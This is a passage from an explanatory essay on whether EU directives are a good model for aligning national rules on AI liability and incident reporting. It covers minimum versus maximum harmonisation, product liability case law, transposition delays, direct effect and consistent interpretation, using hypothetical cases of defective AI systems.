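# EU directives as a model for aligning national rules on AI liability and incident reporting

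## Directives, regulations and the AI rules they are meant to align

An EU directive is a law that requires member states to reach a stated result but lets each write its own national law to do so. The EU has 27 member states, each with its own courts, civil law and regulators, and for decades it has used directives to bring their laws closer together, which EU lawyers call approximation or harmonisation. Product liability, the law on who pays when a defective product hurts someone, has had a directive since 1985. A new directive that covers software and AI systems will soon replace it. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

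When an AI system harms someone, national liability rules determine who pays, and reporting rules determine who must tell the authorities and how quickly. A directive is an obvious candidate for states that want to align these rules while keeping their own legal systems. How well it would work for them depends on how the EU makes law and how national courts treat that law.

### Who makes EU law

Most EU law passes through three institutions. The European Commission, the Union's executive, writes a proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend it and must agree on a single text before it can become law. They usually do, and according to the Council of the European Union's guide *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of the laws made this way pass by the beginning of the second of three possible readings.

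The Council normally votes by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 states, together holding at least 65% of the EU's population. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, it takes at least four states to block a law, and an abstention counts as a vote against. A government can therefore oppose a directive, lose the vote, and then have to get a law it did not want through its own parliament.

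### Directives and regulations

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the treaty that sets out the Union's powers and procedures, defines the EU's two main forms of legislation, directives and regulations. A directive is "binding, as to the result to be achieved", but leaves national authorities "the choice of form and methods" (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2012). A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, in the same words, without a national law to implement it.

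An EU directive sets requirements that each member state implements through its own laws. The working time directive, for example, sets mandatory rest periods and a limit on the working week, and each state decides through its own legislation how employers must comply. Enacting a directive in national law is called transposition. EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* gives the usual deadline as about two years, and states must send the Commission the national measures they adopt.

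Directives suit private law, the law between citizens and companies, because a rule on compensation has to fit into a national code with its own ideas of causation, damage and proof. Identical words in 27 such codes will not produce identical results, so it makes some sense to fix the result and let each state choose the wording. *Directive* (Riesenhuber and Möslein, 2012), an encyclopedia entry on European private law, described the directive as still the most important form of EU legislation in that field.

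Article 288 distinguishes the result a directive requires from the method of achieving it, but lawmakers can write a directive in such detail that little choice of method remains. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), for example, bars member states from keeping stricter or looser rules on matters within its scope.

### The power to approximate national laws

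The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Its main powers to approximate national laws come from Articles 114 and 115 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). The two articles work quite differently.

Under Article 114, the Parliament and the Council may adopt directives or regulations to align national laws, if the object is the establishment and functioning of the internal market, the EU's area of free trade and movement. A qualified majority in the Council is enough. Under Article 115, the Council may adopt only directives, must act unanimously and only has to consult the Parliament. Unanimity gives every state a veto, as the Council notes in *Three voting systems*. The Council adopted the 1985 product liability directive under Article 115, which then had a different number, so every member government at the time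 had to accept its text.

Recent AI legislation has relied on Article 114. The 2024 product liability directive is based on it, as was the Commission's proposal for an AI Liability Directive, withdrawn in 2025. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is a regulation based chiefly on the same article. The treaty therefore lets lawmakers choose whether to align AI rules by directive or by regulation.

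Article 114 also shapes the reasons that lawmakers give. To use it, they must show an obstacle to trade, even if their motive is to help victims. The memorandum to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) therefore argued that businesses selling AI across borders could not tell how national liability rules would apply to them. It cited a study that estimated the gain from targeted harmonisation at 5 to 7% of the production value of the relevant cross-border trade. That figure is a forecast, and the Commission was using it to support its own bill.

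After the EU harmonises a subject under Article 114, states can depart from the common rules only in narrow circumstances. A state may ask the Commission to let it keep an existing national rule on grounds that include public health and the environment. To introduce a new rule, it must meet stricter conditions, showing both new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to that state. The Commission has six months to approve or reject a request, and a request it has not decided by then counts as approved. A state that wanted to add tougher AI liability rules after harmonisation would rarely meet the conditions for a new rule.

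### Primacy, and questions to the Court of Justice

If national law and EU law conflict, national courts must apply EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union laid down this principle of primacy in 1964 in *Costa v ENEL*. No treaty article states it, but according to EUR-Lex's summary of the judgment, the governments that negotiated the current treaties put it in a declaration annexed to them.

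Primacy depends on national judges accepting it, and some have refused. In 2021 the Polish Constitutional Court held that parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice read them, were contrary to Poland's constitution. The Commission sued Poland and won in December 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025) reports the ruling that national courts cannot decide the limits of the EU's powers for themselves. A court with doubts must refer them to the Court of Justice.

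National courts can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret a directive through the preliminary reference procedure, under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. For example, if a claim under a national law that transposes the Product Liability Directive depends on what the directive means by "defective", the judge can pause the case and refer the question. The Court interprets the EU rule, and the national judge then applies that interpretation to decide the case.

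Any national court may refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must do so, unless the question is irrelevant to the case, the Court of Justice has already answered it, or the answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. *Case C-767/23 Remling* (2026) concerned how fully such a court must explain a decision not to refer. The Dutch Council of State, the highest court for immigration cases, had given 11,047 immigration judgments on the merits from 2020 to 2023, 85% of them with only summary reasons. The Court of Justice held that a court of last instance must explain, specifically and concretely, why an exception applies. This duty applies whenever a party relies on EU law, even if nobody has asked for a reference.

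National courts often refer questions to the Court of Justice, but some countries' courts do so far more than others. They sent 580 references in 2025, and an answer took 16.9 months on average, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). Italian courts sent 110, Austrian courts 47 and French courts 17, though France has several times Austria's population. The Court's deputy registrar, Marc-André Gaudissart, noted in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* that more than half of the 63 Polish references concerned two consumer protection directives. Questions about a directive can keep arising for decades, and the Court can settle only those that national courts refer to it.

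The other main way cases reach the EU Court of Justice is the infringement procedure, in which the Commission sues a member state for breaking EU law and can eventually seek fines. Gaudissart counted 50 such actions in 2025, fewer than one for every eleven references.

### Fault liability and strict liability

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls. A man rings with chest pain, and the system gives the call a low priority. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, and he survives with permanent heart damage.

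Under fault liability he has to show that somebody breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the damage. The dispatcher may have ignored an obvious warning sign, the service may never have trained its staff to overrule the system, or the developer may have tested it on too few callers with his accent. If everyone took reasonable care and the system failed anyway, he gets nothing. Even if someone was careless, he may not be able to prove it. The Commission argued in 2022 that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI can make proof "difficult or prohibitively expensive".

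Under the product liability directives, the man in the example can sue the manufacturer, which is strictly liable even if its engineers were careful. He must prove a defect in the product, his damage, and a causal link between the two. The 2024 directive is important for him because it makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the dispatcher's computer or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination does not by itself trigger liability under the directive, so a woman whom a recruitment system rejects because of her sex would need another legal basis.

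The directive also leaves in place national fault rules, which the EU has mostly not aligned. The injured man can therefore bring a strict liability claim against the developer, under rules the EU has aligned, and a fault claim against the ambulance service.

### What a reporting duty is for

An incident-reporting duty requires a company or public body to tell an authority within a set time that something has gone wrong. The AI Act classes systems that rank emergency calls as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties. Once those duties apply, the system's provider (the party that developed it) would have to report the heart patient's case as a serious incident. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report within 15 days of learning of the incident, at the latest, to the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises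 products) in the state where it happened. The provider must also investigate and correct the fault. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must notify the Commission of the incident immediately.

Incident reporting does not compensate the man. It is meant to help future callers, and ambulance services in other countries that run the same software. A liability claim can compensate him fully without the authorities learning anything, for instance if he settles out of court and agrees to keep quiet. He also has to bring the claim himself, whereas the provider must report the incident whether or not he complains.

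In its 2022 memorandum, the Commission described safety and liability rules as "two sides of the same coin" that apply at different moments and reinforce each other. This is partly right, since the prospect of paying damages gives a developer a reason to follow safety rules. But they can also conflict. A report that admits a causal link between the system and the injury could be very useful to a claimant, so a provider that expects a lawsuit has a motive to word its report carefully.

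### The argument for directives as a model

The case for using directives to align national rules on AI liability and incident reporting rests on five premises, all of them necessary, although someone who rejected only the last could still recommend directives for one of the two subjects.

1. National rules differ in ways that matter. The Commission warned in 2022 of "27 different liability regimes" for AI. By default the law of the country where the damage occurs governs a claim, so a developer with customers in ten states has ten laws to reckon with. For the premise to hold, the differences must change who gets compensation, how companies behave or what authorities find out. Different wording is not enough.

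2. A directive can reach the points on which they differ. Two states might share a definition of fault and still part ways over evidence or the size of awards. Even the 2024 product liability directive leaves the calculation of compensation to national law.

3. States will transpose on time and faithfully. Until a state transposes, its citizens mostly live under the old national rules. A state that transposes carelessly, or with an eye to its own industry, can bring back the differences that the directive was supposed to remove.

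4. Courts and the Commission will correct those that do not. This takes a Commission willing to sue, national judges willing to refer questions and follow the answers, and injured people who bring cases in the first place.

5. What works for liability works for reporting, and the reverse. Courts apply liability rules one case at a time, years after the harm. Reporting rules need authorities that can receive a notification and act on it within days, and that can compare it with notifications from other countries. The premise is that the same legal instrument can align both.

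## Minimum and maximum harmonisation, tested on product liability since 1985

Whether a directive can align the points on which national liability rules differ depends partly on how far states may go beyond its text. Under minimum harmonisation, every state must meet the EU standard but may keep or adopt stricter rules. Under maximum harmonisation, also called full or complete harmonisation, a state may require neither less nor more than the directive does on the matters it covers. In liability law, a stricter rule is harder on the business and so usually better for the injured person.

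Some directives expressly allow member states to adopt stricter rules. The 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts lets them give consumers more protection than it requires, and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive has a similar minimum clause.

Other features of directives also leave national laws different, so people sometimes mistake them for minimum harmonisation. Almost every directive covers only part of a field. The 1985 product liability directive covers defective products but not careless drivers or surgeons. States can set their own rules for drivers and surgeons, but this does not give them the same freedom over defective products. A directive may also let each state choose from a set of solutions on a particular point. National laws will then differ, though no state can add a solution of its own.

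In simplified form, the 1985 directive makes producers strictly liable for injuries, and for damage to private property above €500. A shop is liable only if nobody can identify the producer. States may choose whether to allow the development risk defence, which frees producers from liability if they prove that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. National law governs compensation for pain and suffering.

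| What a state wants to do | If the directive is only a floor | If it is floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Let victims claim for €300 of property damage | Yes | No, though victims can still sue for fault or under a contract |
| Raise the threshold to €1,000 | No | No |
| Make the shop strictly liable as well | Yes | No |
| Make the shop liable for its own carelessness | Yes | Yes, because fault is a different ground of liability |
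| Abolish the development risk defence | Yes | Yes, because the directive offers that choice |
| Award more for pain and suffering | Yes | Yes, because the directive leaves this to national law |

Minimum and maximum harmonisation give different answers only on the €300 claim and the shop's strict liability. States can differ on the development risk defence and on awards for pain under either form, so those differences do not show which form the directive takes.

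### The three judgments of April 2002

Council Directive 85/374/EEC has no clause on whether states may go further than it does. Under Article 13, the directive "shall not affect any rights" that an injured person has under contract law, under the general law of non-contractual liability, or under a special liability system that already existed in 1985. The French, Greek and Danish governments relied on this article to defend rules better for victims.

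The Commission sued France over its 1998 product liability law, and the European Court of Justice ruled for the Commission in *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (2002). The French law had no €500 threshold. It made shops, hirers and other trade suppliers liable on the same basis as the producer. It also denied producers two defences, development risk and compliance with mandatory regulations, if a defect appeared within ten years and they had not taken appropriate steps to avert the harm.

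France argued that the treaties had come to attach more importance to consumer protection, that the word "rights" in Article 13 of the directive left room for better national rules, and that the directive's options showed that states could depart from it. The Court rejected each argument. The directive's legal basis, now Article 115, gives states no way to depart from harmonised rules. The treaty provision on consumer protection was added later and concerned the Community's future policy. The options were few and narrow, and did not make the rest of the directive less complete. Unlike the 1993 directive on unfair terms, this one had no clause authorising stricter rules.

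The Court also relied on the directive's purpose, and this reasoning is more contestable. The directive aimed to protect consumers, which the French rules did, but it also aimed to avoid differences in levels of protection, and a more generous French law was one such difference.

Article 13 therefore preserved less national law than France had hoped. Victims could still sue on other grounds, such as fault or a warranty against hidden defects. States could keep special schemes for a single sector, but not a second general system of product liability alongside the directive's.

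The Court also rejected France's more specific arguments. France argued that the €500 threshold denied people access to a court, and the Court answered that people with minor damage could sue under ordinary contract or tort law. It also argued that making suppliers liable produced the same result, because a supplier could bring the producer into the case. The Court replied that this multiplied lawsuits, which the directive is meant to avoid by letting the injured person sue the producer directly. Finally, France argued that because a state could abolish the development risk defence, it could also keep the defence and attach a condition to it. The Court held that a state may remove the defence but may not alter its terms.

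Greece's 1994 consumer law had also left out the €500 threshold. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Hellenic Republic* (2002), decided on the same day, the Greek government argued explicitly that the directive achieved only minimum harmonisation, that Greek law requires full compensation, and that the meaning of "damage" was a national matter. The Court accepted that states decide part of what counts as damage, but held that the directive itself fixes the threshold. Some law-firm pages still call the 1985 directive minimum harmonisation, although the Court rejected that argument.

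The third case came from Spain. María Victoria González Sánchez sued the medical company Medicina Asturiana in Oviedo over a blood transfusion that she said had infected her with hepatitis C. She relied on a Spanish consumer law of 1984, which was more generous to victims than the law that later transposed the directive. Geelhoed (2001), in *Joined opinion of Mr Advocate General Geelhoed*, advised the Court on this case and the French one together. According to the barrister Noel Dilworth (2026), in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*, the Court held that transposition may limit or restrict the rights that victims had under a general national system with the same basis as the directive's. Transposing a directive meant to protect consumers could thus leave some of them worse off.

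In a commentary on the three judgments, Seuba (2002) observed that states could not change the directive's balance, even when the change at first increased consumer protection, as the French rule on suppliers did.

### Eggs, and what governments thought they had agreed

Jette Mikkelsen and Michael Due Nielsen caught salmonella from eggs bought at a shop of the Danish retailer Bilka. They sued Bilka, which brought the egg producer, Skov, into the case. A court in Aalborg ordered Bilka to compensate them and Skov to reimburse Bilka. This was normal in Denmark, where retailers had long been answerable for the liability of everyone before them in the supply chain. A higher Danish court then asked the Court of Justice whether the directive allowed retailers to be held liable in this way.

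In *Skov Æg gegen Bilka Lavprisvarehus A/S* (2006), the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could make retailers answer for the producer's fault, but not for the producer's strict liability beyond the cases the directive lists, such as an unidentified producer. The Court took its reasons from the Commission's 1976 proposal. If every supplier were liable, every supplier would have to insure, and prices would rise. Each supplier would also sue its own supplier until the claim reached the producer, even though most suppliers pass goods on unchanged and only the producer can influence quality.

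The minutes of the Council meeting of 25 July 1985, at which ministers adopted the directive, were strong evidence for Denmark. They recorded an agreement between the Council and the Commission that each state could set its own rules on the liability of intermediaries, and a wish that states with better consumer protection would not use the directive to reduce it. The Court set both statements aside because nothing in the directive's text reflected them. For Denmark to make retailers strictly liable, the EU legislature would have to change the directive.

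Governments voted for the 1985 directive on one understanding, and 20 years later it turned out to mean something else. Legislators can guard against this by stating the degree of harmonisation in the law, as the 2024 product liability directive does. Without such a clause, the outcome is hard to predict. The Court inferred maximum harmonisation from the wording, purpose and structure of the 1985 directive, so it could reach the opposite conclusion about another directive with the same gap.

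Three Danish ministers, Espersen, Bendtsen and Barfoed, wrote to the Commission to ask for an amendment. They expected the ruling to restrict consumers' claims against intermediaries and lead to more numerous and complicated lawsuits. Kristensen, a member of the European Parliament, went further in the written question *Product liability* (2006), telling the Commission that Danish consumers could no longer hold a retailer liable. That was an overstatement, because a retailer could still be liable if fault was proved. For a family with food poisoning, though, proving that an egg farm was careless is much harder than proving that the eggs were contaminated. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2018), the Commission had seen no need to amend the directive beyond a 1999 extension of its scope.

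### What stayed national

The ceiling applies only to the matters that the directive regulates, and it left a good deal out.

Five states used the option to remove the development risk defence. Finland and Luxembourg removed it for all products, Hungary for medicines, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products derived from the human body, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC of 25 July 1985* (2018). A drug company that proves nobody could have known of a side effect therefore escapes strict liability in some member states but not in others. Removing the defence for only some products is hard to reconcile with the Court's insistence that states may not alter its terms. The Court did not have to decide the point, because the Commission's complaint against France concerned the condition attached to the defence.

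States could also cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. National law still governed compensation for non-material damage, such as pain and grief, and the calculation of awards. A victim in one state can therefore receive much more than a victim in another who proves the same defect in the same product and has the same injury.

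The directive does not cover the liability of service providers either. After a defective hospital bed burned a patient during surgery, the Court held that states may make a hospital strictly liable for the products it uses, provided they do not limit the producer's own liability. An ambulance service that relies on software made by someone else is in the same position as that hospital.

Evidence was the hardest area to divide between EU and national law. The directive puts the burden of proof on the victim, but national law decides how a court weighs the evidence. Mr W, a Frenchman, was vaccinated against hepatitis B in 1998 and 1999 and developed symptoms of multiple sclerosis within months. There was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease, and the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed the claim. France's highest civil court then referred questions to the Court of Justice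 of the European Union, which ruled in *N. W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD and Others* (2017) that national rules may let a judge find a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence. Such evidence could include the short interval after vaccination, the lack of any family history and a significant number of similar reports.

The Court also set limits on national rules of evidence. A state that accepted only certain medical proof could make claims excessively difficult or impossible, which would undermine the directive. A state that treated causation as automatically proved whenever certain facts were present would relieve the victim of the burden of proof that the directive imposes. Between those limits each state can follow its own practice, so a claim based on the same evidence about the same vaccine could succeed in one country and fail in another without either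 country breaking EU law.

A person injured by an opaque AI system will often depend on this kind of inference, and therefore on the practice of the country where the case is heard.

### What the Commission found in 2018

The Commission had reported on the directive every five years or so but had never evaluated it. In 2016 it launched an evaluation covering 2000 to 2016. Its contractor, Technopolis, found 798 product liability claims in the courts of the EU's then 28 member states. Victims won 476 of them, about 60%. The number of claims per year rose from 30 in 2000 to 59 in 2016.

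This is fewer than two claims per state per year on average, which is implausibly low for all the cars, medicines and machines sold in Europe. The European Commission warned that the real number is higher. A network of lawyers had searched whatever databases each country had, and some countries had very little. The main public databases for France leave out first-instance decisions, so the French count covers only appeal courts and the supreme court. The directive also does not require states to report how they apply it.

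The 60% success rate has the same problem, since it covers only the cases that databases happened to include. It is also weak evidence about harmonisation, because a single rate for 28 countries cannot show whether similar victims had similar outcomes in different countries.

Most disputes probably never reached judgment. According to the European Commission, the parties settled 46% of cases by direct negotiation, 32% went to court, 15% went through mediation, arbitration or similar schemes, and 7% went through insurers or other routes. These shares are rough because they come from a public consultation that drew 113 online replies from across Europe. A targeted survey of more than 400 people and organisations drew only 26 complete replies.

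The contractor also could not compare the directive with what came before it, because no data from the 1980s exist, and could not reliably measure costs and benefits. The Commission still concluded that the directive was an adequate tool. Industry was broadly satisfied with it, but consumer organisations complained that victims had to prove a causal link at their own expense and with less technical information than the producer had.

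The evidence on digital products was even more limited. The contractor found one case, from Bulgaria, in which the claimant sought about €800 for data lost on a defective external hard disk. He lost because he could not prove that the data had been on the disk before it broke down. The Commission said it could not reach a definitive conclusion about new technologies.

### The arguments for a floor and for a ceiling

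The argument for a ceiling is about trade, because a ceiling assures producers that no state's strict liability rules will go beyond the directive, while a floor does not. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, credited the directive with helping to remove legal differences that could distort competition, by striking a fair balance and giving companies a level playing field (*European Commission Questionnaire on Liability for Defective Products*, 2006). Employers had an interest in saying so, since a ceiling also protects them from stricter laws.

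Uniform strict liability gives a company only some of that certainty, because fault rules, awards and procedures still differ between states. If those differences are what make cross-border liability hard to predict, a ceiling on one type of claim takes rights away from victims without making liability much more predictable for businesses.

Minimum harmonisation avoids the losses that Spanish and Danish consumers suffered, and it lets a state try something new. Denmark had decades of experience with holding retailers liable for producers' defective products. Its ministers offered to share that experience with the Commission, and other states could have learned from it. Room to experiment matters even more for AI, because nobody has much experience of which liability rules work. Under maximum harmonisation, if the EU's first attempt turns out badly, states cannot show that an alternative is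 better within the area it covers.

A ceiling also makes mistakes slow to correct. In 1999 the Commission consulted on abolishing the €500 threshold. When France and Greece cited the consultation in their defence, the Court replied, correctly, that it did not release them from the law in force. Lawmakers did not remove the threshold until the 2024 directive, 25 years after the consultation. Under minimum harmonisation, any state could have dropped it in the meantime.

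The objection to minimum harmonisation is that it guarantees no convergence above the minimum. States may add so many rules of their own that a business sees little difference from having no directive at all. How serious this is depends on whether stricter liability laws keep goods out of a market or raise prices enough to matter. The main empirical claim for maximum harmonisation is that they do, but the Commission's 2018 evaluation had no data to test it, more than 30 years after the directive was adopted.

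The case for a ceiling may be stronger on narrow technical points, such as definitions, where states gain little from variation. If "product" included software in one state and excluded it in another, both developers and victims would face confusion. The case may be weaker for rules on who pays, because variation there often reflects a deliberate choice to protect victims more.

### Whether the same text gives the same result

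States do not always copy a directive's words, and the Court does not require them to. The Commission once sued the United Kingdom over the wording of its development risk defence. The Court judged the defence by the result British courts would reach. According to the case summary *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*, the Court found in 1997 that the British provision did not conflict with the directive, partly because British law had an overriding rule on how to interpret the provision.

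Identical wording does not guarantee identical results either. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and judges have to decide what that is. The European Commission described two cases that show how much judges decide. In one, a driver swerved off the road, and a side airbag went off, hit him in the neck and caused a stroke. The courts examined whether the producer had correctly calculated the risk of the sensors misfiring. Two courts rejected his claim, a higher court overturned that, and the parties settled. In the other, the front brakes of a two-year-old motorbike seized. The rider won without having to identify a specific flaw in design or manufacture, because the court inferred from expert evidence that the brakes must have had a defect.

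The Court of Justice can narrow such differences when a case reaches it. In 2015 it ruled that a pacemaker from a series with a potential defect may itself count as defective, without proof that the individual device was faulty, and that the cost of an operation to replace it is damage. The ruling binds courts throughout the Union. It would also help people harmed by software, since every copy of a program may share the same flaw.

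A question about the directive's meaning can take a long time to reach a court, though. A patient known as LF received a vaccine in France in 2003, became progressively ill from 2004 and sued the manufacturer in 2020. Under the directive, a victim has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer. France's highest civil court held that with a progressive illness the three years could not begin until the patient's condition had stabilised. Dilworth notes that English courts, which applied the same directive for decades, had not moved towards that test.

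The lower French court then asked the Court of Justice. Medina (2025), the Court's adviser in *LF v Sanofi Pasteur SA*, sided with the French test and argued that the directive's absolute ten-year limit was invalid for people whose progressive illness had kept them from suing in time. In March 2026 the Court rejected both proposals. It held that the three years run from when the damage has definitively become apparent, however the illness develops afterwards, and that the ten-year limit stands. But it confirmed that LF could bring a separate fault claim, for instance by arguing that the manufacturer had kept a product on the market while knowing of its defects.

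The Court took four decades to settle when a three-year time limit begins, and a victim's chances under the old French test depended on where they lived. Procedural law adds differences that no ruling on the directive can remove. The Commission found that the cost and length of court proceedings vary substantially between states, and that this affects injured people more directly than producers. Someone with a modest claim may reasonably give up in one country but go to court in another, even though both countries define a defect the same way.

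## Transposition, and what happens when a state is late or departs from the text

A victim's chances also depend on whether the state has transposed the directive on time and correctly.

### The steps

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new product liability directive, gives states a little over two years, until 9 December 2026, to transpose it. Until then a state may keep its old law, but it may not pass anything that would seriously compromise the result the directive requires, as the Court of Justice held in 1997 in *Inter-Environnement Wallonie*, a Belgian case about waste.

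Ministry officials go through the directive article by article, identify national rules that already meet it, and decide whether to amend an existing act or write a new one. They also choose among any options the directive offers. The bill then goes through consultation and parliament, and an election or a coalition dispute can delay it. In a federal country, several parliaments may have to act. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

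Once the law is in place, the state must notify it to the Commission. Since a 2019 ruling against Belgium, it has also had to show which national provision carries out each provision of the directive. The Commission checks whether the notified measures cover the whole directive, and then whether they do so correctly. The check for correctness is slow because officials have to understand a rule within a foreign legal system. According to its *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Commission planned to pilot AI tools in 2026 to help its staff with these checks.

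### Late, incorrect and over-ambitious transposition

A state is late if it has not notified the Commission of complete measures by the deadline. It transposes incorrectly if the law it has in force falls short of the directive or contradicts it. If it goes beyond the directive with a wider scope, stricter rules or heavier procedures, the Commission calls this gold-plating.

Under minimum harmonisation, a state may add requirements beyond those in a directive, a practice known as gold-plating. Where a directive also sets a maximum, as the 2024 product liability directive does, any addition it doesn't authorise is incorrect transposition, and the Commission can sue the state, as it sued France.

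The European Commission wants less gold-plating, even where it is lawful, because it raises costs for companies that sell across borders. But the strict retailer liability that Denmark had to give up would count as gold-plating under the Commission's definition, and Danish consumers were better off with it. Nobody knows how common the practice is. States can flag their stricter rules in a database they share with the Commission, but they do not.

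Late transposition is easier to count than departures from a directive's text. The European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard covers 1,022 directives that states should have transposed by the end of November 2025. On average, states had not notified full transposition of 1.1% of them, up from 0.8% a year earlier, and only 13 states met the 1% target.

This figure makes states look more punctual than they are, because most of the 1,022 directives are old and nearly every state transposed them long ago. For the seven directives whose deadlines had passed in the previous three months, the average deficit was 61.9%. Overdue directives were 9.7 months late on average, and over the past five years that average has ranged from 7 to 18 months.

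In 2025 the Commission opened 370 infringement procedures for late transposition, covering 36 directives. If each directive bound all 27 states, that is about 38% of the possible cases. The rate was far higher for the recast Energy Efficiency Directive, due in October 2025. Every state except Czechia received a warning letter over it, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. Cullen International's *Transposition status of key EU environmental directives* (2026) reports that six states had transposed it by June 2026.

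The European Commission also gives an average of 1.1% for incorrect transposition, with 291 open cases on 81 directives. This is probably too low, because it depends on how much national law the Commission's officials have checked, and they were still examining a very large number of notifications. Only the Court can rule definitively that a state has transposed a directive incorrectly.

The Commission's latest annual enforcement report, covering August 2025 to July 2026, counts some 2,000 breaches of EU law being pursued, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026). That total covers more than late transposition of directives. It is also hard to compare with earlier years, because the Commission has changed how it reports. In the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025*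 (2026), members regretted that the Commission had published no annual monitoring report for 2024, after publishing them for more than 40 years.

### Relying on the directive itself

Suppose that on 10 December 2026 a private company starts selling a program that calculates insulin doses. In March 2027 it tells a patient to inject far too much, and she suffers brain damage. She lives in a state that has not transposed the 2024 directive.

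The directive covers her case because it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December, and the old directive still governs those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed the gap.

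A person harmed by defective software could bring a strict liability claim against the company if her state had transposed the directive. If her claim was plausible, the court would have to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity made a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court would have to presume it once she showed it was likely, though the company could try to rebut the presumption. Her state's old product liability law has none of these rules on evidence and may not cover software.

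A claimant can sometimes rely on EU rules in court without national legislation, which lawyers call direct effect. Since the 1970s, the Court of Justice has accepted that a person can invoke a directive against the state once the transposition deadline has passed, if the provision is unconditional and sufficiently precise. The main justification is that a state should not profit from its own failure to legislate. That justification does not extend to private companies, which have no power to transpose directives.

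The leading case is *Faccini Dori* (1994). Paola Faccini Dori signed up for an English correspondence course near Milan's central station and cancelled a few days later. A 1985 directive gave consumers at least seven days to withdraw from such contracts, but Italy had not transposed it. The Court agreed that her right was clear enough, but held that she could not rely on the directive against the company claiming payment, because a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. Allowing this would have let the Community create immediate duties for individuals by directive, which the treaties permitted only by regulation.

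Carl Otto Lenz, the Court's adviser in the case, had urged it to decide the other way for the future. The rule produces odd results. A British health authority dismissed Helen Marshall, a dietician, at 62, when men could work until 65. In 1986 she won by relying on the equal treatment directive, because her employer was a public body. A dietician in a private clinic could not have done the same. A software company that sells across Europe also has to follow the new rules in every state that transposed on time, so it can hardly claim that they surprised it. The argument for the rule is that a company can only insure and set prices according to the law in force where it sells.

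The Court has found narrow ways around the rule. When a directive gives specific expression to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as freedom from discrimination, the Charter itself can apply between private parties. This could help someone rejected by a private employer's AI system because of her religion. It does not help the patient, because the Charter contains no right to compensation for defective products.

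She would have a stronger claim if a public hospital had written the program for its own use. The directive treats those who develop a product for their own use as manufacturers, and direct effect would let her invoke it against a public body, but not against the private company. The hospital might still dispute that it had put the program into service "in the course of a commercial activity", as the directive requires.

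### Reading the old law in line with the directive

She may also be able to rely on consistent interpretation, under which national courts must read their law, as far as possible, so that it achieves the result the directive requires. The Court of Justice set out how far this duty goes in *Marleasing* (1990). A creditor, Marleasing, asked a Spanish court to annul the founding contract of a company called La Comercial, which it said was a sham meant to keep assets out of creditors' reach. Spanish contract law seemed to allow this. A 1968 directive, which Spain had not transposed, listed the only grounds for declaring a company void, and Marleasing's was not among them. The Court held that the Spanish judge had to read national law in line with the directive, even though the Spanish rules were older.

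National courts must interpret national law in line with a directive as far as possible, so a directive can cause a private party to lose a case even though it cannot bind that party directly. Because of this duty, Marleasing, a private company, could not rely on an argument that Spanish law had seemed to give it.

National courts' duty to interpret national law in line with a directive does not require them to read that law against its wording (*contra legem*), as the Court has said repeatedly, for instance in *Adeneler* (2006). In the same judgment, it held that the general duty begins only when the transposition deadline has passed. In *Dansk Industri* (2016), the Court added that judges must abandon their own settled case law where necessary.

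National judges decide how far their own law can be interpreted, and they do not always follow the Court of Justice. In *Dansk Industri*, a private employer had refused severance pay to a dismissed worker of about 60 because he could draw a pension. Because the case involved age discrimination, the Court of Justice told the Danish judges to reinterpret the Danish rule or else set it aside. Denmark's Supreme Court held later that year that the rule was clear and that the court had no authority to set it aside.

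The outcome of the patient's case may depend on whether her state's old law defines a product as a "movable" or a "tangible movable". A court can read "movable" to include software, but many judges will find that they cannot read "tangible movable" that way.

The rules on evidence are easier to interpret in line with the directive. As the hepatitis B vaccine case showed, a judge may already infer a defect and a causal link from circumstantial evidence. Logs showing the same error in other patients' doses could be enough. But the claimant has to obtain the logs, and whether a court can order the company to hand them over depends on national procedure. In a country where judges rarely order a party to produce documents, she might not be able to get the kind of order the directive provides for.

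If the court interprets the old law to cover software and the patient proves her case, the company must pay for her injury. She can also bring a fault claim against the company, or against a clinic that ignored an obviously wrong dose.

### Making the state pay

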